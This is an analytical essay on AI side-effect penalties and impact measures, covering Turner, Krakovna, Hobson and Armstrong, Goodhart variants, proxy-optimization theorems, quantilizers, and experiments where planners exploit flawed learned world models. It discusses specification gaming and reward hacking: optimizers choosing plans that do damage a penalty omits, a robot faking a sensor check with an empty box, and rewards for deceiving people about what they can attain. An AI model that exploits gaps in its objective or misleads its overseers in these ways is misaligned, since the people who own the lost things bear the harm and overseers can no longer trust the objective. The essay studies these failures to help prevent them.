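Turner (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, argues that discussions of impact should not start by asking how much the world's state changes. People find an event impactful when it changes their ability to get what they want, regardless of how much of the world it alters. For example, rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would be a huge change to the world's state but would matter to no one.

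Turner infers that a good measure shouldn't depend on how the agent represents the world. Learning that steam consists of molecules doesn't change what people worry about. Any description of the world will do if it can represent what one cares about, as long as it isn't absurd, such as one that treats everything as a single state.

By this theory the archive's owner has suffered a real loss, because the owner wanted the archive and can no longer have it. But the attainable utility penalty depends on the agent's own auxiliary goals. Turner explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that in the first experiments these goals were random functions of the environment's state, so they could not refer to anything the state left out. Turner notes in the bucket discussion that when an agent sees only part of its environment, the functions apply to its sensory inputs instead. That helps if the robot's camera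 ever sees the archive. The penalty would still not register the loss if the robot shredded the papers but left the boxes in place, unless some auxiliary goal required opening a box.

Turner may not regard this as a failure. The measure's stated purpose is to stop an agent from catastrophically taking power away from people, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. An owner who has lost an archive can still give the robot orders, so a penalty could fully meet Turner's standard even if the archive burns.

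Michael Cohen, another participant in the bucket discussion, offered a reason to expect the penalty to track human concerns without any information about them. For most utility functions, the bucket's contents matter only as a means to something else. If the robot spills them, the attainable value of those functions falls by roughly the cost of replacing the contents, so an expensive salt mixture gets more protection than a cheap one. The argument works for the industrial water but not for the husband's bathwater, which has no use, or for an archive that serves no purpose except to its owner. To penalize the loss of either, the measure would have to include the rare utility function that values the thing for itself, and weight it heavily.

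In the comments on Turner's post, the reader riceissa objected that judging impact this way requires understanding human values in detail. Matthew Barnett replied that auxiliary goals might work even if they were slightly wrong. He cited *Conservative Agency*, which found that agents tended to preserve their ability to pursue the correct reward even when the auxiliary set did not contain it. In those experiments, however, the correct and auxiliary rewards both depended on the same recorded state, so an agent that kept its options open for one usually kept them open for the other. This overlap does not protect a variable that the state omits.

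John Wentworth raised a further difficulty in the same comments. A person's utility depends on variables in their own model of the world, so a designer has to choose between protecting what people can actually attain and protecting what they expect to attain. Protecting expectations rewards deception, because if the archive's owner never opens it and believes it is safe, the owner's expectations stay as high after the robot destroys it as they were before. Turner agreed that the formal definitions were not yet good enough to serve as an explicit objective, and said that the penalty is meant to get around this by targeting only catastrophic loss of power.

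### Krakovna's rejoinder: which representations agree

In the bucket discussion, Krakovna called the talk of molecules a distraction and restated Armstrong's objection as a dilemma for Turner. If the auxiliary goals contain information about human preferences, Turner and Armstrong don't disagree. If they contain none, it doesn't help that the measure gives the same answer under different representations, because it does so only for representations consistent with the true human reward r. A representation φ is consistent if it never merges states that people value differently:

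$$\phi(s) = \phi(t) \ \Rightarrow\ r(s) = r(t)$$

The restriction is unavoidable because a measure that agreed across all representations would have to agree with the one that merges everything into a single state, where every penalty is 0. A designer who doesn't know r can't check whether a given φ satisfies the condition. The four-state model violates it because the owner values the merged states differently, but the designer can't tell this from the model. Turner called the summary "very cogent" and said a deeper disagreement remained about what such a measure has to achieve.

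The relative reachability penalty can vary even among consistent representations, because it counts states. In the eight-state model, the penalty for destroying the archive is 0.5. Suppose the designer also records which of three orders the folders are in, and the robot can rearrange them freely. The archive then has three intact conditions and one destroyed condition, so destroying it makes three quarters of the states unreachable and the penalty rises to 0.75. If the designer instead records which of three heaps the robot has swept the ashes into, the archive has one intact condition and three destroyed conditions that remain reachable from one another. Destroying it then makes only a quarter of the states unreachable, and the penalty falls to 0.25. The owner cares about neither the order nor the heaps. An auxiliary reward of 1 for an intact archive would avoid the problem, but only if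 someone thought to include it.

Krakovna's remedy is to put human preferences into the measure through the weights on states or auxiliary goals. Designers may be able to infer these weights without asking anyone, since the starting state contains evidence of what people want. If an archive is kept in labeled boxes in a dry room, somebody probably wants it. Cohen suggested looking for high-level features that people seem to be optimizing simple functions of, and penalizing irreversible changes in those features. Both methods need observations of the archive or of how its owner treats it, such as repairs, backups and visits. Cohen's method has little evidence to use if the owner treasures the archive but leaves it alone for years.

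By 2021, Krakovna thought a measure probably could not be both useful and free of human values. In an AXRP interview that year, Krakovna said the state description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in human reward, and hoped an agent would learn suitable features by doing tasks for people. A household robot, for instance, would learn to represent vases and dishes, and designers could compute the penalty over those features. Krakovna had not tried to build this. The approach could fail in the archive example, because if none of the robot's tasks involved the archive, training would give the robot no reason to represent it.

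Ricardo Meneghin, commenting on Turner's post, was more optimistic. He thought any useful agent's representation would closely match human intuitions about what matters. The agent would ignore the air it displaces, because the air doesn't affect its utility, and would represent humans in detail, because they do. But by the same reasoning it would ignore the archive, which affects the owner's utility and not the agent's. A representation that an agent learns for its own purposes should therefore be least reliable for things unrelated to its task, which are the things a side-effect penalty is meant to protect.

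### Hobson's answer: later consequences

Donald Hobson proposed judging a difference by its consequences, in an attempt to avoid using human preferences at all. Suppose somebody will later tip the bucket into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts in the water are slightly wrong. Changing the salts now would have an enormous effect later, even though the water would look the same.

Hobson distinguishes good descriptions of a physical system from bad ones by how well they support prediction. Total energy is a good description because its current value gives its value at any later time. The velocities of random dust specks soon become useless for prediction. A hash of every object's position is the worst, because this code changes completely if any position changes slightly. The robot gets one hour to act and a second hour in which it could reverse the action. The action counts as reversible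 if the robot could use the second hour to bring all the good descriptions close to what they would have been had it done nothing.

Armstrong replied that people's idea of "the same" doesn't match physical similarity. Someone who needs any liquid will accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, while for the widow any change to the contents is irreversible. Hobson answered that significance could be defined without human judgment, by the size of the future consequences or even just the amount of energy involved. A robot that must not knowingly affect large amounts of energy may still reshuffle a well-shuffled pack of cards, but it may not twitch its elbow in a way it has calculated will cause a hurricane. Hobson also called the proposal a rough sketch and would not have been surprised if nothing like it worked.

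The archive is a hard case for Hobson because the model tracks none of the consequences of losing it. To penalize the loss, the robot would need a model that predicts and tracks the owner's grief or search for a missing letter. If the owner dies without ever looking, there may be nothing to predict. Measuring the loss by energy also gives odd results, because burning a paper archive releases a lot of heat and deleting a digital copy releases almost none, though the owner loses the same thing.

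An undetectability test in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* has a similar limit. It measures how much randomly sampled data from perhaps fifty years in the future an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had ever run. Armstrong and Levinstein compare a low-impact AI to a nineteenth-century Londoner who appears in no surviving record. The loss of one archive would be very hard to detect in such a sample, so the test would count it as a small effect, however much the archive mattered to its owner.

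### Harmless and harmful omissions

One criterion can cover both Hobson's reactor and Armstrong's widow. Merging two concrete states is harmless if nobody has reason to prefer one to the other, either for itself or for what it makes possible later. The merger is harmful if somebody has such a reason, the agent can turn the better state into the worse one, and nobody can reverse the change. For the reactor, the reason comes from the consequences, which a good enough predictive model would include. For the bathwater and the archive, it depends entirely on what somebody values, and no amount of physical prediction can supply that.

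This criterion is stricter than Krakovna's consistency condition if r measures only how good a state is at the moment. A consistent φ could then merge the two side rooms with different doors if they are equally good places for a robot to stand, even though the robot can leave only one of them. The comparison therefore has to use V_r, the value attainable from each state, and not just the reward r in it.

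An omission can also become harmful after the designer has checked it. In a comment on Turner's post, Kaj Sotala gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. Leaving out the height did no harm while nobody could fly. Once airplanes existed, the old rule would have exposed every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Similarly, the owner of duplicate parking receipts has no use for them while the originals exist, but if a robot shreds the duplicates this year and the originals burn next year, the owner will have no copy left.

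## Why stronger optimization favors hidden damage

An abstraction can leave out something people value and still cause no harm for years, because few of the agent's possible plans affect what was left out. A robot that wandered the house at random might never disturb the archive. But a planner picks the plan with the highest score, so it can choose harmful plans often even if they are rare.

### The best of many plans

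Suppose a designer sets the penalty weight so high that the planner can only choose plans with no abstract penalty. Of these plans, 99% are clean and 1% permanently damage something the model omits. Rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for clean plans and between 0 and 1.2 for damaging ones. The planner samples some number of plans at random and carries out the one with the highest reward. The last column of the table subtracts 1 point for each case of damage, assuming the owner valued the lost thing that much.

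| Plans sampled | Chance that the best one does hidden damage | Average reward | Average reward minus cost of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 16% | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 81% | 1.10 | 0.29 |

A sixth of the damaging plans earn more than 1, which no clean plan can do. They make up only one plan in 600, so a sample of ten will probably contain none of them. A sample of 1,000 contains at least one 81% of the time, and a damaging plan is then certain to win. For n samples, the exact chance of hidden damage is

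$$P_n = 1 - c^n + \frac{c^{\,n-1}}{120}, \qquad c = \frac{599}{600}$$

The term 1 − cⁿ is the chance that at least one sampled plan earns more than 1. The last term, which is always below 1%, covers the cases where no plan earns more than 1 but a damaging one still earns the most.

This result assumes that hidden damage sometimes earns more reward than any clean plan can. If the damaging plans earned between 0 and 1 like the others, the chance of damage would stay at 1% however many plans the planner sampled. If they earned at most 0.8, the best of 10 would do damage about 0.14% of the time and the best of 100 practically never. A strong optimizer would then be safer than a random one, because it would select against damage that doesn't increase reward. But if damaging plans can earn even slightly more than clean ones, stronger optimization makes damage more likely. If they earn up to 1.01,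 the best of 1,000 does damage about 10% of the time and the best of 10,000 about 63%.

We should expect damage to raise the planner's score in some cases, because omitting a variable from a penalty removes a constraint. The best plan under fewer constraints scores at least as high as the best plan under more, though whether it scores strictly higher depends on the case. The robot gains by destroying an archive that fills useful storage or blocks the shortest route, but not by slashing a painting in a room it never needs to enter.

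### Which Goodhart effects apply

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relationship to the goal. For a side-effect penalty, the proxy is task reward minus the abstract penalty, while the goal is task reward minus the penalty people would assign to all the permanent damage.

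In a regressional effect, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting plans with a high proxy also selects for high noise, so the chosen plan is predictably worse than its score. The sampling example partly fits, because the score overstates the value of exactly the plans that do hidden damage, and selection favors them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the regressional effect as probably the easiest kind to beat. The remedy is to use Bayes' rule to estimate how much of a high score is noise. The robot's designer could discount high scores this way only after learning that some plans do hidden damage and roughly how many.

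Selecting for error can make further optimization useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. In the sampling example, the size of the loss also matters. If the owner valued the damaged thing at only 0.1 points, the average value after subtracting damage would be about 1.02 at 1,000 samples and still rising.

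Hidden damage fits best as an extremal effect, in which selection pushes the world into states where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a subtype, model insufficiency, in which someone simplifies the measure because they lack observations or prefer a simpler one, and the simplification is accurate enough in ordinary cases. In the sampling example, the abstract and concrete penalties agree for 99% of plans, but never for plans that earn more than 1. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal effects harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change is sharp. Someone who checked 100 ordinary plans would have an 85% chance of seeing none that earned more than 1.

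A causal effect occurs when the optimizer's own actions change the relationship. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and the windmills then alter the wind. False recovery routes can arise this way. Suppose the robot used to enter the two side rooms equally often, so the designer weighted them equally and the averaged chance of getting out was correct for a typical visit. If a planner then sends the robot only to the room that locks, because that room gives slightly more reward, the weights are wrong for every visit.

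Manheim and Garrabrant also count metric manipulation as a causal effect, as when a teacher changes the grades instead of teaching. A robot that destroys an archive its model omits isn't manipulating the metric, because the penalty calculation never depended on the archive. It would be if the model tracked the archive and the robot put an empty box where a sensor checks for it.

Adversarial effects require an agent with goals of its own that responds to the choice of measure. A planner confined to the four-state model can't represent the archive, so it can't pick a plan because the plan does damage that the penalty misses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reserve the term for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and they judged the models they were training too weak to do this. An agent that knew what the penalty omitted could choose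 damaging plans directly, without having to sample hundreds of clean ones.

One adversarial subtype is closer to the robot's situation. In this subtype, a regulator adds its own measure to an agent's existing goal, and the agent's search then produces extremal effects. Task reward minus a penalty has this form. The result is adversarial only if a planner counts as a separate agent, but the mechanism is extremal either way.

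### Attributes nobody mentioned

The sampling example assumes that damage improves the optimizer's score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives this from scarcity. In its model, a state s is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and people's utility U(s) increases with each one. Resources are limited, so a possible state must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also increases with each attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. A robot maximizes a proxy utility that increases with some attributes and doesn't depend on the rest, which the paper calls unmentioned.

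By their Theorem 1, if the robot's optimization settles on a state, every unmentioned attribute has its lowest possible value there. To prove this, suppose the robot had settled on a state in which an unmentioned attribute k was still above its minimum. Lowering k a little would free resources without changing the proxy, and the robot could increase the proxy by using those resources to raise a mentioned attribute. So the original state did not maximize the proxy, and the robot would not have settled there.

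Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy contains only ad revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, eventually dropping below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

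For example, suppose the lowest possible value of each attribute is 0, and the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. As the robot shifts resources toward the proxy, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is then 10, but the robot can still raise it to about 14.1 by increasing revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each and reducing the other two to 0. Utility then falls to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

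Theorem 1 alone doesn't imply that the final state is bad, since people might care very little about the unmentioned attributes. Theorem 2's condition for harm is that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exhausts resources or lowers utility below u. The condition holds if and only if, for every such proxy and every u, a low enough minimum for an unmentioned attribute guarantees that optimization eventually brings utility down to u or lower.

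An omitted variable corresponds to an unmentioned attribute. A side-effect penalty adds a group of attributes that earn the robot no reward but lower its score if it reduces them. Suppose the website starts with all four attributes at 5 and the reward is ad revenue alone. With no penalty, revenue rises to 10, everything else falls to 0, and utility falls from 20 to 10. With a strong penalty on any loss of engagement quality or diversity, those two stay at 5, revenue rises to about 7.07, and well-being, which the penalty omits, still falls to 0. Utility ends at about 17.1. The incomplete penalty prevents most of the loss here, unlike in the three-route example, where it only moved the damage from the box to the archive.

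The analogy is weakest on whether the optimizer gains from damage. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot can always convert a bit of any unmentioned attribute into a bit of a mentioned one. Real omitted variables are often useless to the agent, like the painting in the unused room, and Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect their destruction. The proof also requires attributes that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but an archive that is either intact or destroyed can only free its resources all at once.

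The model also contains no irreversible changes, and one of the proposed remedies relies on this. A person gives the robot a new proxy at regular intervals, made up of the attributes that currently matter most. Each round improves utility if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast. If diversity has fallen too far, for example, the next proxy can reward it and the robot will restore it. This remedy would fail if the robot had destroyed an archive, because no later proxy could bring it back.

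Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy, which is close to an ideal side-effect penalty, is for the robot to hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out. If the proxy values the remaining attributes as people do, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

### When the proxy includes everything

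Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this model covers only "subset proxies", which leave attributes out. A proxy can also depend on every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by adding two things that people don't value equally. Or it can measure something merely correlated with what people want. Penalties can fail in similar ways. The four-state model yields a subset proxy because it omits the archive. A penalty that distinguishes only "copies exist" from "no copies" depends on the archive, but too coarsely. A false recovery route is an error about what actions do.

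Neth also argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. In one of Neth's examples, utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraints are 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and x, y ≥ 0. Optimization ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the start is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if the start is (2, 2). The condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee harm. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest value, and optimizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

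Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It requires that some unmentioned attribute start above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimization eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the archive example, the condition holds if the archive exists now and nothing the robot could achieve would make up for losing it. This is much easier to judge than compactness, but only for someone who has thought of the archive. Neth adds that all of these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm comes.

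*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that leave nothing out. It calls a proxy catastrophic if expected human value falls to its lowest level as optimizing power grows without limit. In the paper's simplest setting, the world has finitely many states, people value each between 0 and 1, and the proxy must match people's values in all but a fraction β of states. If people value every state below 1, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever β is large enough to allow a mismatch in one state. Such a proxy can be built by giving the worst state a value of 1.

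Their example is a railroad junction with two switches and therefore four states. People value three of the states at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains crash, at 0. A proxy that values the crash at 1 but agrees with people about the other states is right about three of the four states, yet a strong optimizer using it will crash the trains. If the states are continuous, a catastrophic proxy exists however small the permitted error, because the proxy can overvalue the worst state over a region small enough to keep the error within the limit.

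Cross and colleagues also answer Neth's call to look beyond subset proxies. They consider proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. Optimizing some proxy of this type drives human value down to a level η or below exactly when there is a state worth η or less in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another. In their example, a program trained to care about both the number of meals a restaurant serves and customer satisfaction may still buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely. Similarly, a penalty that tracks the archive but gives it too little weight can still leave the optimizer better off destroying it.

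These theorems establish that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues state that the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one, and they describe the spike as an unnatural function. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might yield, which they leave to future work. An omitted variable is a more plausible mistake than a spike, because a designer only has to leave out the archive to save computation, rather than misjudge one state in a very particular way. This omission affects every pair of states that differ only in the archive.

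A planner may not find a catastrophic flaw in its proxy. With 20 switches, the railroad has 1,048,576 states. If the proxy wrongly scores just one of them highest, a planner that samples states at random needs about 727,000 tries for an even chance of finding it, while a planner that computes the exact maximum will choose it every time. The danger therefore depends on how common the flaw is, how thorough the search is, and whether exploiting the flaw raises the proxy score.

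### Models that reverse a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats a related problem, in which the reward is correct and the planner's predictions are wrong. Write J_T(π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π when transition model T describes what actions do. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

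If T is the real world and T′ is the planner's model, the planner ranks π′ above π even though π is better in T. This definition considers only whether the model puts policies in the wrong order, while most measures of a model's quality consider the size of its prediction errors.

Such reversals are practically unavoidable on large sets of policies. If the set includes a region in which every action probability can vary slightly in every direction, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities, and each model has a direction of steepest improvement at that point. If the two directions agree everywhere, the models rank all policies identically. Wherever they disagree, a small step can improve the policy under one model and worsen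 it under the other, and the two ends of that step are a reversed pair. The result also holds for sets that contain only policies close to the best one.

A reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, so the paper also gives a bound on large reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest share of probability on which the two models disagree for any state and action. No two policies can be reversed by more than ε under both models as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

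$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If the models disagree on at most 1% of the probability and the designer can tolerate reversals of 1 point, this safe horizon is 11 steps. For a horizon of 100 steps, the models could disagree on at most about 0.01%.

The definition doesn't apply directly to side-effect penalties because it compares two models with the same states and reward, whereas an abstraction changes the states, and a reachability penalty changes whenever the dynamics do. However, the main theorem covers any two ways of assigning expected discounted reward to policies, including two different reward functions in one world. A designer with a concrete model can get two such reward functions by calculating the concrete and abstract penalties for each concrete state and action, then subtracting each penalty from the task reward.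 With the inaction baseline, the state must also include the time, because that penalty depends on it. Unless the two reward functions rank all policies identically or one ranks them all equally, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The theorem doesn't imply that this reversal involves serious damage, or that the planner's top choice is one of the two policies.

The safe horizon applies less well here. The four-state model predicts what it tracks without error, so δ is 0 and the safe horizon is infinite, but the planner still destroys the archive because the error is in what the penalty assigns value to.

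For the room that locks, the merged model predicts a one-half chance of getting out where the true chance is 1 or 0, so δ is 0.5. With ε at 1, the bound then gives a safe horizon of only about 2.4 steps. But shortening the horizon that much in the reachability calculation would make the penalty nearly useless. The discount factor would be about 0.59, so a guaranteed way back that takes ten steps would have a reachability of about 0.005, almost the same as no way back.

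### Limiting the search

If strong optimization finds rare damage, a designer could optimize less. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimization turns harmful, and that general-purpose AI systems therefore need a principled limit. The sampling example supports the claim that this point can't be located in advance. Average value after subtracting the damage peaks at about 25 samples if the lost thing is worth 1 point and at 7 samples if it is worth 10, and a designer who doesn't know about the damage can't calculate either number. The paper also argues that serious harm is plausibly the default under strong optimization. This claim is harder to accept because it rests largely on the lack of proof that the gap between proxy and goal is harmless.

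Neth suggests stopping optimization when things start to get worse, then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving, but Neth notes that the effects may be delayed or hard to notice. If an effect is hidden and irreversible, stopping at the first sign of trouble is too late to prevent the loss.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits optimization in advance. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of a program that has to win money on the stock market and whose goal leaves out whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the things a careful person might do. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*,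 explains, no action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Here D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, and Q_q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. If 1% of base plans do hidden damage and q is 0.1, then in the worst case all of them rank in the top tenth and make up 10% of the plans there. The bound holds for any kind of damage, including kinds no one has thought of. This is an advantage over a side-effect penalty, which needs a variable for whatever it protects.

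The next table applies quantilizers to the plans from the sampling example.

| Choice of plan | Average reward | Chance of hidden damage | Guaranteed upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random plan | 0.50 | 1% | 1% |
| q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.5% | 10% |
| q = 0.01 | 1.01 | 17% | 100% |
| q = 0.001 | 1.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Highest-reward plan | 1.20 | 100% | 100% |

With q at 0.1, the robot gets about a fifth less than the maximum reward and only 5% less than the best clean plan. It also gets slightly more than the best of ten samples (0.95 against 0.91) at nearly the same risk. *When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's more general result that quantilizing gets the most proxy reward of any method that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. The guarantee no longer limits the risk of damage once q is no larger than the share of damaging plans. With q at 0.001,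 the quantilizer does worse than the best of 1,000 samples, because every plan in the top thousandth does damage.

Quantilizing loses little performance here only because a tenth of the plans are good. If one base plan in a million accomplishes a task, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, because the inequality that limits damage applies equally to success. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the extreme case of a system that samples once from what a good person would do. Such a system is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

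Choosing q also requires estimating how bad the damage could be. Carey writes true performance as U + I, where U is the explicit reward and I is everything it leaves out. If I is never positive and averages at least −k in the base distribution, then the quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected U minus k/q. The assumption that I is never positive fits hidden damage, which can only lower performance. If the lost thing is worth 1 point, k is 0.01. With q at 0.1, the guarantee is then about 0.85, compared with 0.49 for a random plan. If the lost thing is worth 10 points, the guarantee drops to about −0.05, and the random plan, at 0.40, is the safer choice. Carey also shows that the guarantee disappears if the overlooked part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

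Carey tested quantilizers trained on human play in three games with flawed rewards. A car earned reward for moving right instead of for reaching the finish, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three games, and the quantilizers did better at the intended tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, the quantilizers were clearly better only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. The experiments are good evidence against unlimited optimization of a flawed reward, but weaker evidence that quantilizing is better than imitation.

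The guarantee also depends on what counts as one action. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* warns that if an agent quantilizes separately over many episodes, such as days of trading, correlations between them can add up to a much worse outcome. Suppose the robot's model omits ten copies of the archive, and a careful person would delete a copy on one day in ten. The chance that this person deletes all ten copies in ten days is one in ten billion. If deleting a copy is always the highest-scoring action, a robot that quantilizes each day with q at 0.1 deletes one every day and destroys the whole archive in ten days. Quantilizing once over complete ten-day plans would keep the chance to at most one in a billion, but the designer would need a base distribution over everything a careful person might do in ten days.

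## Evidence from learned world models and software agents

A planner does hidden damage when its model has a gap and its search exploits that gap. Recent experiments document both conditions, but mostly in separate systems. No experiment found so far tests them together with a reachability penalty, though one may exist.

### Plans that succeed only in the model

Many robot planners use a latent world model, which predicts the future as lists of numbers instead of images. A neural network called an encoder turns each camera image into one of these lists, called an embedding. A predictor then estimates the next embedding from the current one and the agent's actions. The encoder acts as a learned abstraction map, because a planner that works only with embeddings can't distinguish two situations with the same embedding.

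Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested two common planners on three released models of this kind, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. The planners search for actions that lead to a goal image, and they score each plan by the distance between its predicted final embedding and the goal's embedding. One planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), samples 300 action sequences, fits a new distribution to the 30 with the smallest predicted distance, and samples again from it. After 30 rounds, it returns the distribution's mean as its plan. The other, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), also improves its plan by repeated sampling.

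Most benchmarks record only whether an agent that can replan along the way eventually reaches the goal. Tian and colleagues instead took the planner's current plan after every round of a single search and ran it in a simulator. They call a plan genuine if it reaches the goal there, and adversarial if the world model predicts success but the plan fails in the simulator. The term "adversarial" comes from image recognition, where an optimized pattern of colored blocks can make a classifier report a cat, and it doesn't imply an opponent with its own goals.

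In DINO-WM's Wall task, an agent has to go through a door into another room. CEM's plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, although their predicted cost had kept falling. After 60 rounds, the success rate was 28%. Value similarly rose and then fell in the example of sampling more and more plans, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a theoretical reason to expect such reversals.

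Among the problems a planner solves in some round, the adversarial rate is the share its final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems in some round, but its final plans failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. In all 61 cases where the researchers could compare the successful plan with the final one, the final plan had the lower predicted cost under the world model. Rates ranged from 0 to 68% across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven had rates of 14% or more, and these included both planners and all three models.

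The researchers traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, and the search settled on actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. After further training on corrected positions, CEM's adversarial rate fell to 5% and its success rose to 82%, while the same training on uncorrected positions hardly helped. This is strong evidence that the search had exploited the gap, because the same search did little harm once the researchers closed it.

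The world model's predicted cost distinguished adversarial from genuine plans barely better than chance, because the planner had already optimized both kinds to look successful. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the rate on Wall to 37%. On Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, the rate stayed at 16% because almost all the actions were already within that range.

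The researchers' repair is a round-trip check, which tests whether a plan's actions fit the movements that the model predicts for them. A small network first learns from real data to estimate which actions lead from one embedding to the next. During planning, it makes the same estimate from the predicted embeddings. A plan whose actions differ from the estimate gets a higher cost:

$$\tilde{c}(a) = \hat{c}(a) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\|^2$$

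Here ĉ(a) is the predicted cost of plan a, ẑ_t is the predicted embedding before block t, g is the small network, and λ is a weight that the planner rescales in every round. These world models predict one embedding for each block of five actions. H is the number of blocks, and s(a_t) is the sum of the actions in block t. The check uses the sum because the order of the actions in a block can't be inferred from the embeddings before and after it. For example, stepping left and then up ends in the same place as stepping up and then left. On TwoRoom, another task with a door, a network could estimate the sums almost perfectly, but its estimates of the individual actions were no better than always guessing their average.

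| World model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round, then lost | Adversarial rate | Final success | Final success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 75 of 111 | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 64 of 122 | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 64 of 137 | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 35 of 110 | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 25 of 151 | 17% | 62% | 72% |
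| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 25 of 152 | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 15 of 104 | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 15 of 178 | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 12 of 165 | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 13 of 185 | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 3 of 48 | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0 of 46 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0 of 50 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

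MPPI's adversarial rates are for its average plan, but its success rates are for a sampled plan, which is the one the released software executes.

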